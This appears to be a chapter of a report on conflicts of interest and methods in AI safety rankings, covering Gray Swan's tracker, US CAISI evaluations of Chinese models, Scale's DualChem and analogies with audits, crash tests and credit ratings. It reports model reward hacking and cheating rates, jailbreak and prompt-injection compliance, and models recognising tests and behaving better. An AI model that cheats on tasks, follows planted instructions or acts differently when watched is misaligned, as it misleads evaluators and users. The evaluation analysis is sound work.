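Kolter holds senior positions at both Gray Swan and OpenAI. *Research-First AI Security*, published by Gray Swan, lists him as co-founder and chief scientist. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit above OpenAI's business, named him as chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across all of OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that he would sit on the non-profit's board and observe the for-profit board's meetings, and that his committee can request a delay to a model's release.

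So the chief scientist of the company that publishes the ranking also oversees safety at the company whose model came first on reward hacking. If GPT-6.2 Astra had done badly, readers might have asked why his committee hadn't delayed its release. This is a conflict of interest whether or not it ever affected a score, just as a judge has to step aside from a brother's case however fair the judge may be.

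Gray Swan has an independence policy and says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica. Those two commitments rule out a developer paying for a particular result, but they don't remove the conflict created by Kolter's work for OpenAI or by Gray Swan's other business with the companies it ranks. To remove it, Gray Swan would need to keep Kolter out of any testing decision that affects OpenAI's scores and let outsiders confirm that it had.

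There is no public evidence that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped to design Gray Swan's competition on prompt injection, but Google's models led on that hazard. A company that wanted to flatter OpenAI could presumably have put it first there too. That argument is limited, though, because a small bias in one test would not affect the others.

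A more useful comparison is CheatBench, a rival test by the Center for AI Safety that also measures how often models cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Gemini and Grok scored 75% and 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Both testers found that Claude Opus 5.5 cheats relatively little and that Grok cheats a lot. But any OpenAI model in the CheatBench ranking must have scored at least 39%, so CheatBench doesn't support OpenAI's lead on Gray Swan's test.

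OpenAI's models may simply have improved. CheatBench's results predate GPT-6.2 Astra, and the two tests use different tasks. The Center could largely settle the matter by testing the newer model. Gray Swan could also lend its private questions to a government tester and ask it to repeat the OpenAI results. This should be practical, since Gray Swan has already worked with Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation on prompt injection research.

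Nvidia's last place on prompt injection is weaker evidence of Gray Swan's independence than it seems. Nvidia co-developed most of the benchmarks, but this one may not be among those 12, because Gray Swan was running prompt-injection competitions before it announced the Nvidia tests. If it isn't, Nvidia's bad result can't show whether helping to write a test helps a company pass it.

Gray Swan may also gain when another company's model scores badly. On 2 December it added prompt-injection results for an entry called "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)". Gray Swan has used the name Cygnet for its own hardened models, so this appears to be Nvidia's model with Gray Swan's protection. If so, the ranking compares Gray Swan's product with the unprotected original, and a worse score for the original makes the product look better. Gray Swan should keep its own products out of the main table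 or have somebody else test them.

The same update added a credit to Meta on the reward-hacking test, on which OpenAI leads. This suggests that Meta, which also has a commercial interest in how models rank, contributed to the test. Judging a benchmark's independence therefore means checking who helped with it as well as who owns its publisher.

### Three ways to pay for a safety ranking

| Ranking | Who pays | Who sets the tests | What ranked companies do |
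|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | MLCommons, which has member companies | A working group of companies, academics and civic groups | Help to write the rules |
| FAR.AI's Security Leaderboard | A non-profit with philanthropic donors | FAR.AI | See the findings before publication |
| Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker | A company with investors and paying customers | Gray Swan, with Nvidia on 12 of the 17 | Buy testing and help to design some of it |

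Gray Swan has the most direct commercial ties. It sells security products and testing to businesses and leading laboratories. It has also raised $40 million, with Wing Venture Capital and Madrona as lead investors, and will use some of the money to strengthen its relationships with the laboratories, according to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*. Developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have named Gray Swan as a security evaluator in 11 recent system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.

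As with Arena, the most likely temptation is to avoid findings that would embarrass all the customers at once. A company that sells security also gains when buyers are frightened, which gives it an incentive to publish alarming findings. These pressures might balance out, but readers can't check that from the scores.

Gray Swan would struggle to qualify as an independent evaluator under the standards that others in the field have proposed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators working inside AI companies should have no other significant commercial business with them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Both documents concern evaluators with special access to a company,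 so they don't strictly apply to a public ranking. But a ranking that officials use in a law or contract could affect developers at least as much as a private report, so it would be odd to hold its publisher to a lower standard.

Commercial funding does pay for a lot of testing. Gray Swan has given more than $1 million in prizes to people who attack models in its competitions, and has tested 147 models that way. FAR.AI's ranking began with four. Donations may not cover testing every new release, and they can stop if a philanthropist loses interest. A company with customers has a reason to keep its ranking current.

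An association of developers has money and technical knowledge, and its members are more likely to accept a grade when they helped design the test. But an association that needs its members' consent may find it hard to make a test that several of them would fail. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between developers and outside evaluators, who work without uniform rules. Developers in an association can influence the evaluator from within, because they take part in its decisions.

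On conflicts of interest alone, FAR.AI's arrangement is the best of the three, provided that it names its donors and no single donor could close it down. Adding public money or a levy on all developers would make it better still, by paying for wider testing without letting any company choose its tester. Experiments on inspectors outside AI, described in a later section, suggest that who pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports.

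Until such a body exists, an official can give more weight to findings that testers with different funders agree on. xAI's models did badly on FAR.AI's estimate of cost, Gray Swan's test of reward hacking and the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench. The three tests covered different dangers and probably different versions of Grok, so they can't be combined into one reliable score, but it would be hard to blame xAI's poor results on any one funder. The evidence for OpenAI's first place on reward hacking so far comes only from Gray Swan.

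## Evaluation by governments: the United States, and national rankings elsewhere

A government can fund testing with taxes, so it doesn't need the developers it ranks to be its customers. But it usually wants its own country's companies to succeed. The main US evaluator is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and the evaluator's best-known public reports compare Chinese models with American ones.

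### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

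The center's aims have become openly national. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for it, including wider adoption of American AI at home and abroad and tracking competition with China. The list does not mention telling buyers which models are safe. The mission statement on the center's NIST page now includes ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

The center also depends on American developers for access to their models. By May 2026 it had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hatheway. It needs no agreement to test a Chinese open-weight model, because its staff can download the weights and run them on their own servers. The center might lose its early access to OpenAI's models if it published a harsh report on OpenAI, but it runs no such risk with DeepSeek. Even without political pressure,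 this difference would push its published work towards criticism of Chinese models.

### What the evaluations found

The first comparison appeared on 30 September 2025. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones (three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic) on 19 benchmarks. On software and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were much larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in content they encountered.

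In May 2026 CAISI published a fuller set of scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Test | Private questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | No | 32% | 46% | 32% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | No | 74% | 79% | 73% | 81% |
| PortBench (software) | Yes | 44% | 60% | 41% | 78% |
| FrontierScience (science) | No | 74% | 72% | 74% | 79% |
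| GPQA Diamond (science) | No | 90% | 91% | 87% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Yes | 46% | 63% | – | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | No | 97% | 92% | 90% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | No | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | No | 96% | 94% | 92% | 99% |

CAISI combined these results much as Epoch AI does, but it fitted individual tasks instead of whole tests, gave every task the same slope and weighted the five fields equally. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The scale works like Arena's, so if DeepSeek has a 50% chance of success on a task, Claude should have about a 76% chance.

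DeepSeek had presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Most of the disagreement comes from three tests, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro lost to Claude Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points. CAISI built two of the three, and it estimated V4 Pro's score on the cyber test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, from only part of that test. V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests and trailed it by one point on GPQA Diamond. A reader who cares mostly about science and mathematics could reasonably side with DeepSeek.

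DeepSeek's score fell from 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified to 44% on the private PortBench, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell similarly, from 73% to 41%. Either both models had seen the public test (contamination), or PortBench is much harder for models of this strength.

The July 2026 report on a model from another Chinese company was more favourable. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's general ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious cyber requests even when testers used a jailbreak. But it never refused to help build working exploits, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

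The way that report handles safeguards makes the American models look better than any version a customer can get. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 when it measured ability, and switched them on when it measured safety. Each choice makes sense separately, because the first shows the most a model can do and the second shows what the public can reach. But the public version may refuse some of the cyber work on which the unguarded version scored well. CAISI discloses this, though a buyer comparing the charts could easily miss it.

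### A government that ranks its rivals

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited criticism when he presented the 2025 results, announcing that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted that the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and pointed out that CAISI's chart showed the gap between the two countries widening, while Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant.

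The choice of American models deserves more criticism than it has received. Every American model named in the DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 comparisons came from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models resisted attacks far better than Google's and xAI's in FAR.AI's tests. The 8% figure for jailbreaks in 2025 therefore covers only models from two careful companies, and an average that included Grok might have been much worse.

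The measurements themselves are fairly defensible. CAISI says it fixed its set of tests before it saw the results, whereas a developer can choose which scores to advertise. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score, which makes a faulty set-up less likely. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. It also published results that didn't suit Lutnick's message, such as the finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests.

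Evaluators outside government also find that Chinese models are behind. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models lagging over the past year. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is slightly above the Epoch AI and Mozilla figures.

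So the scores seem broadly trustworthy, and any bias is more likely to come from which models the center tests in public and how politicians describe the results. The center could answer much of the criticism by running the same security tests on Grok, Gemini and Meta's models and publishing those scores too. China may soon have a counterpart. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities have started to build a state-led safety benchmark covering problems such as data leaks and false answers.

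### DualChem: a vendor writes the state's test

In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from the research partnership it formed with the center in February 2025. Experts selected its 600 questions, which cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous. A chemist might ask one for a good reason, but the same answer could help someone make something harmful. Scale withholds the questions from developers.

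Scale ran about 30 models on DualChem. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop. With 600 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The gap between the typical and best scores is too large to be due to chance, but the test can't reliably separate leading models that are 2 or 3 points apart.

As with the chemistry in Microsoft's tables, a high score isn't good news in itself. More worryingly, models often recognised that a question was dual-use and answered anyway. Scale's researchers expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Scale also wants to know how much a novice gains from a model. Accuracy on questions doesn't measure that, so a tester would have to compare novices with and without the model.

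The arrangement has practical advantages, since Scale knows how to build tests and the government knows which dangers worry it. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. But whoever writes the questions and has experts rate their severity has already decided much of what counts as dangerous.

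Scale also sells to model developers, and Meta owns nearly half of it. Questions stay hidden from developers only if Scale separates the people who know them from the people who serve those customers. Scale has another reason to make DualChem look successful, because it hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields.

The government could reduce these risks by owning the questions, adding some that Scale never sees, and repeating a sample of the runs with its own staff. It has the skills to do at least some of this. CAISI wrote PortBench, and in August 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on blind datasets in a closed environment (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). But that programme starts with image analysis, so it won't replace a chemistry test soon.

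### The White House's unpublished framework

The center also takes part in a voluntary testing scheme whose rules aren't public. The White House asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release so that officials can assess the cybersecurity risks. It says it discussed the scheme with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Semafor defends the secrecy, arguing that the scheme's real use is to give the government a head start in understanding what new models can do. It argues that knowing how well a model attacks or defends computer systems has strategic value, and that any government would keep this knowledge private. Semafor also thinks critics overestimate how much there is to hide ("there isn't a ball to hide yet"), because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. It compares the situation with aviation in the 1920s, before decades of accidents and regulation made flying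 safer.

Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, argues that the public can't rely on government testing as a second opinion on developers' claims without knowing who the evaluators are and what they look for. According to reports he cites, the White House won't disclose which companies the framework covers or which "trusted partners" get early access to models. People may suspect favouritism when officials approve a model, or a grudge when they restrict one, as they did when they put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that officials should withhold anything that would help an attacker, but he wants narrow restrictions instead of a secret process.

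Londoño's argument is stronger, because the reasons for secrecy apply much more to the findings than to the rules. A hacker gains nothing from knowing how a covered model is defined. There may be good reasons to hide what an unreleased American model can do, and developers might stop volunteering models if they expected bad results to become public, but neither concern justifies hiding the criteria. The center's reports on Chinese models list the tests, computing budgets and scores without including a working attack. The comparison with aviation also gives Semafor's position little support, because crash investigators publish their findings so that every airline and manufacturer can learn from them.

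The rules matter more because the testers may soon work closer to politicians. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report relayed by CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could speed up testing, but it would also bring the people who measure a model closer to those who decide whether its developer is in favour.

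### What Britain's institute publishes

Britain's AISI publishes studies of particular dangers, reports on individual models and an overview of trends across the industry, but no regular table that ranks models. It also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which CAISI used for the agent tests in its reports on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2. Shared software makes results from different countries easier to compare, so Inspect may help a future index more than a British ranking would.

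Some of AISI's reports do put models in order on one hazard. In July 2026 it tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, together with its American counterpart. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: score for turning known software flaws into attacks | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
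| "The Last Ones": average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is a better basis for comparison. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

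The order of the three groups looks solid, but the exact scores are less reliable. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench here but 21.4% in CAISI's evaluation two weeks earlier, and UK AISI and CAISI don't explain the change. They also report the leading American models' network results as a group average. An official can use that average to see how far Kimi K3 is behind, but a buyer can't use it to choose among the American models.

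AISI may have good reasons not to rank models. It relies on agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release, and a developer that expected to come last might cooperate less. A detailed report is also more useful than a rank to an official concerned about one danger. But AISI's reports are of limited use to buyers, who need the same tests on every model they might choose.

### Open tests in Ukraine, a disputed one in Russia

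In August 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation launched the Ukrainian LLM Leaderboard, which ranks AI models by how well they work in Ukrainian. The ministry's AI centre built it with the Ukrainian Catholic University and lang-uk, a group of language researchers. The leaderboard tests models on translation, summarisation, finding answers in documents, logic and mathematics problems, and school tests at the level of Ukraine's university entrance exam.

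According to the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, international rankings had mostly tested models in English, or in Ukrainian with machine-translated questions that hid real mistakes. A ministry choosing a model for a public service can now look up a relevant score. The team has put all the results, code and data online, so a developer that doubts its ranking can repeat the test.

Because the leaderboard's questions are public, developers can train on them. One of its two main designers, Yurii Paniv, also leads work on Lapa, a Ukrainian language model whose team used the same testing method while training it. Any high score for Lapa would need careful checking, which the open data allows outsiders to do. A small hidden set of questions would help with both problems. The leaderboard doesn't yet cover safety, but its team plans to add ethics and the handling of personal data.

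Russian officials and companies are still arguing about whether the country's test should be open. On 13 August 2026 a working group discussed a national set of questions and reference answers for checking whether AI systems respect "spiritual and moral values" and suit the Russian market. The FSB, the state security service, wanted the test closed so that developers couldn't prepare their models for it. Companies replied that a fully closed test would make development harder because they couldn't check their models in advance. Sostav, citing the newspaper Kommersant, attributes the original concept to the technology company Yandex. Yandex denies presenting a concept and says it only argued for open content.

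Under the proposed compromise, developers would practise on a public set, and a closed set with the same topics but different wording would determine the result. AILuminate already divides its prompts in a similar way. As with AA-Omniscience, a large gap between public and closed scores would be a warning sign.

Two tiers work well for mathematics, where an outside expert could confirm the correct answer to a hidden question. They work less well for values, because the examiner decides which answer is right. A developer that failed the closed part might never learn which opinion its model was supposed to hold. The United States also has a political test, which counts how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's claims. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI was checking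 models for another government's positions, whereas the Russian test could require developers to build in those of their own government.

The Russian government says the proposals are still under discussion, and nobody has settled who would write the questions. The industry wants a joint commission of officials, companies and experts. If the security service wrote the closed set alone, developers could learn from the public set which subjects to be careful about, but not which answers would pass.

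## Ratings outside AI: the World Bank, factory inspections and crash tests

AI rankings are so new that nobody knows how reliable they will be once laws and contracts depend on them. Some older ratings in other fields have been used that way for years. One of them, a World Bank index, failed so badly that the Bank shut it down.

### The World Bank's Doing Business index

The World Bank's Doing Business reports compared the regulations that local firms faced in 190 economies, according to The Anchor's *World Bank discontinues ease of doing business reports after ethics review*. Bank staff collected data from private-sector contributors in each country, scored the countries on indicators such as starting a business and paying taxes, and ranked them by overall score.

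China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials complained that this ignored their reforms. In October 2017 the draft of the next edition put China 85th. This was awkward because the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and China was one of the most important. Machen, Jones and colleagues, lawyers whom the Bank later hired, reconstructed what happened next in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (2021).

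Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had staff recalculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Staff then considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of their average, but the same change would have raised the scores of similar countries. Finally, a few of the index's managers looked for individual entries they could justify changing. They changed three, which raised China's score by nearly a point and put it back in 78th place.

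At least one of these changes was defensible on its own. Experts disagreed about the effect of a Chinese law on secured loans, and the managers decided to give China more credit for it. The bias came from reviewing only China's doubtful entries, and only for changes that would help China.

An AI tester could bias a ranking in the same way while making only correct changes. Suppose models A and B each fail 200 of 1,000 tasks, and 5% of each model's failures are correct answers marked wrong. If the tester rechecks only A's failures, it corrects 10 results and A leads by 81% to 80%, although the models are equally good.

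The 2020 edition had similar problems. A draft list of the countries that had improved most put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who by then oversaw it, told staff to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. They checked Jordan's data and found it correct, so they raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects that the index measured, and a better score would make the advice look effective. Djankov also had staff withhold credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan. When he learned that a planned change of method would lower Azerbaijan's score, he brought the change forward.

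The people named in the report disputed much of this. Kim said his staff might have mistaken his interest in China's rank for an instruction to improve it, and the lawyers found no proof that he had ordered an improper change. Georgieva wrote that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, according to Devex's *The World Bank's Doing Business scandal*. Djankov denied any part in revising the 2018 edition, but the lawyers concluded from emails and building-access records that he had been involved. He said two senior officials for the Middle East had prompted the change for Saudi Arabia, but they denied asking him to displace Jordan. He said his decisions on Azerbaijan were correct.

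Staff did not report the problem to the Bank's managers until June 2020 (World Bank, 2021), after Djankov had left. Many had feared for their jobs, and they had few written rules to cite against him. The Bank paused the next edition of the index, then abolished the index on 16 September 2021.

The lawyers had recommended several safeguards for future editions, including written procedures, regular outside audits and senior approval for changes of method. They also suggested keeping the rankings within the team until they were final, and giving outside researchers the underlying data. Romer, who had been responsible for the 2017 edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the affair confirmed his concerns about how easily country rankings could be manipulated.

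Several AI rankings have the conflicts of interest that damaged Doing Business. Arena and Gray Swan sell services to companies they rank, much as the Bank sold advice to Saudi Arabia. The lawyers warned that such sales can look like "a pay-to-play scheme", even without proof that a client has bought a better score. The Bank also depended on capital from the countries it ranked, as an industry association depends on its members.

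The comparison is weaker for the scores themselves. Doing Business staff had to judge what a law meant, while anyone can rerun an open coding test and check whether the published score is roughly right. Outsiders can't rerun a private test, so its publisher has more need of an outside auditor.

AI rankings would also need much faster corrections. China's altered rank stood for almost three years before the Bank acknowledged data irregularities (World Bank, *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement*, 2020). By then, people would be choosing among different AI models. Doing Business normally announced a new method in one edition and applied it in a later one, but an AI index that waited a year might use saturated tests for most of that time. Its publisher could instead announce each change before seeing how it affects any model, then publish old and new scores side by side for a few months.

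### Factory auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Auditors could lose their certification for a false report and could serve the same plant for only three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, would cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

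Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the state's pollution regulator. They studied 473 plants around the state's two largest cities and chose about half at random to follow new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever the report said.
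- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some of these plants without telling the auditors in advance, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems. The table shows the results for particles in the air, one of eight pollutants in the main analysis.

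| Readings | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system: within the legal limit | 93% | 41% |
| Old system: just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| New system: just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors were apparently inventing numbers just low enough to pass. Across all the pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from better firms choosing to take part.

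Pollution fell too, though by how much is less certain. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system had readings 0.21 standard deviations lower than the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% cut in emissions. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

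The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for plants just over a limit.

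The experiment can't show which of the four changes made auditors more honest, because every plant under the new system got all four. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few for clear results. The changes probably also depend on each other. Paying auditors from a common pool does little good if plants can still shop for a lenient one, as does random assignment if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. The accuracy bonus may have helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began. But it began for all the auditors at the same time, so something else that changed then could have caused the jump.

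Gujarat adopted much of the package in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee, according to J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and her colleagues belong. Academic auditors also recheck the work, according to 3ie, which funded the evaluation.

An AI developer that hires its own tester has the same power over that tester as the Gujarat plants had over their auditors. A regulator could copy the Gujarat reforms by charging developers a levy, assigning testers at random and having a second laboratory repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeating a fifth would be a serious deterrent to falsification. If each report has an independent 20% chance of being checked this way, a tester who falsifies ten reports has about an 11% chance that none of them will be checked.

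Repeating a test may be easier for AI, because a second tester can give the same model the same questions, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But both testers would need to use the same harness, or they could get very different scores even if both were honest. Random assignment also requires a large supply of testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while few organisations can test a leading AI model for dangerous abilities.

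Better information reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could punish the worst offenders. The US government's AI testing center works under voluntary agreements, so even an accurate and damning report might change little.

Plants in both groups also knew when their auditor was coming, so they could have run their filters harder that day. Unannounced visits solve that problem for factories, but they wouldn't solve evaluation awareness, because a model may recognise a test from its content.

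### Crash tests

Crash ratings have a better record than Doing Business or the old audits in Gujarat, partly because car makers have little control over which car the tester gets. Manufacturers can sponsor tests of their own cars by Euro NCAP, the European rating body, and each of its member organisations can sponsor the assessment of at least one car a year, according to DrivingElectric. But according to RAC's *What is Euro NCAP?*, Euro NCAP decides which version to test and usually buys the cars anonymously from dealers.

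If a car model isn't on sale yet, Euro NCAP picks cars at random at the factory or from a list of serial numbers. Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained* rules out any car that isn't from normal production or that the public couldn't legally buy. Evidence that a car was specially prepared invalidates the result, even if it emerges after the test.

These checks would have prevented the Llama 4 mismatch on Arena, which now relies on a written promise from the developer. An AI tester could come closer to Euro NCAP's practice by opening an ordinary customer account under another name and using it to repeat some tests after the launch. It would have to keep repeating them because a model, unlike a car that has been sold, stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can change it at any time.

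In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurers' body on which Frazier based his AI consortium, runs its own crash tests. Both the IIHS and Euro NCAP make their tests harder as cars improve. Euro NCAP updates its requirements every three years, according to its *Car safety testing*. The IIHS found that almost every car had a good rating on its older frontal test (in AI terms, the test was saturated), so it added a harder one in 2012. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) describes the new test, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour.

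Car makers respond to crash-test ratings. Only about a third of the vehicles that the IIHS tested in the first two years of its side-impact programme earned a good rating, but by 2011 78% of current designs did, Automotive Fleet reports. According to What Car?, critics accuse car makers of designing cars just to score well with Euro NCAP, which replies that this should be encouraged because its tests cover what matters most for preventing deaths and serious injuries.

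That reply is convincing only if good ratings go with fewer deaths on real roads, and the American evidence suggests they do. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars rated good on the newer frontal test were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Work Truck's *Vehicles With Good Side-Impact Safety Ratings Reduce Driver Risk* (2011) reports that, among vehicles with side airbags, drivers of those rated good were 70% less likely to die in a driver's-side crash.

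The IIHS produced both figures about its own ratings, though the side-impact study used federal crash data and accounted for drivers' age and gender. People who choose safer cars may also drive more carefully in ways such studies miss. An earlier study, *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005), found a clear trend towards fewer deaths in better-rated cars, but not in every group of vehicles. The two middle grades were less reliable, because death rates in cars with those grades didn't always fall between the rates for cars rated good and poor.

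When most products earn the top grade, a rating can also hide differences that still matter. On most measurements in the IIHS side test, at least three-quarters of the vehicles scored in the good range. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests and real-world driver death risk* found that the measurements still predicted deaths. An AI index that gives letter grades should therefore publish the scores behind them. This won't always help, because a benchmark score can't rise above 100%, whereas the forces on a crash dummy can keep falling.

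Designing for the test is riskier with AI than with cars. A door strengthened for a crash test also protects people on the road, but a model that has memorised the answers to a test may be no better at anything else. A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform better than usual, which a car can't do. And someone trying to misuse a model can keep changing the attack until it works, whereas a crash barrier stays the same from one test to the next.

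Ratings of AI models are also harder to check because a developer may replace a model within weeks, while the side-impact study drew on crashes from 2000 to 2009. But the IIHS pooled many car designs to find out whether its rating predicted deaths in general, so it didn't need ten years of crashes for each one. AI researchers could likewise test whether models with better safety scores cause fewer incidents, even if each model is on the market only briefly. They would need reliable incident reports and usage figures for each model. Without usage figures, a popular model could look dangerous simply because it has more users.

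### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the largest ones charge the borrowers they rate. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974, when it began charging borrowers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with those given to the same bonds by Moody's, which was already charging borrowers. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose to the same level afterwards. They rose only for bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, either because it expected higher fees or because the borrower was weaker.

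This is good evidence that payment can affect a rating, but it doesn't show that investor-paid agencies are always better. Qin and Zhou's *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* found that S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay. Fitch, which borrowers pay, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate.

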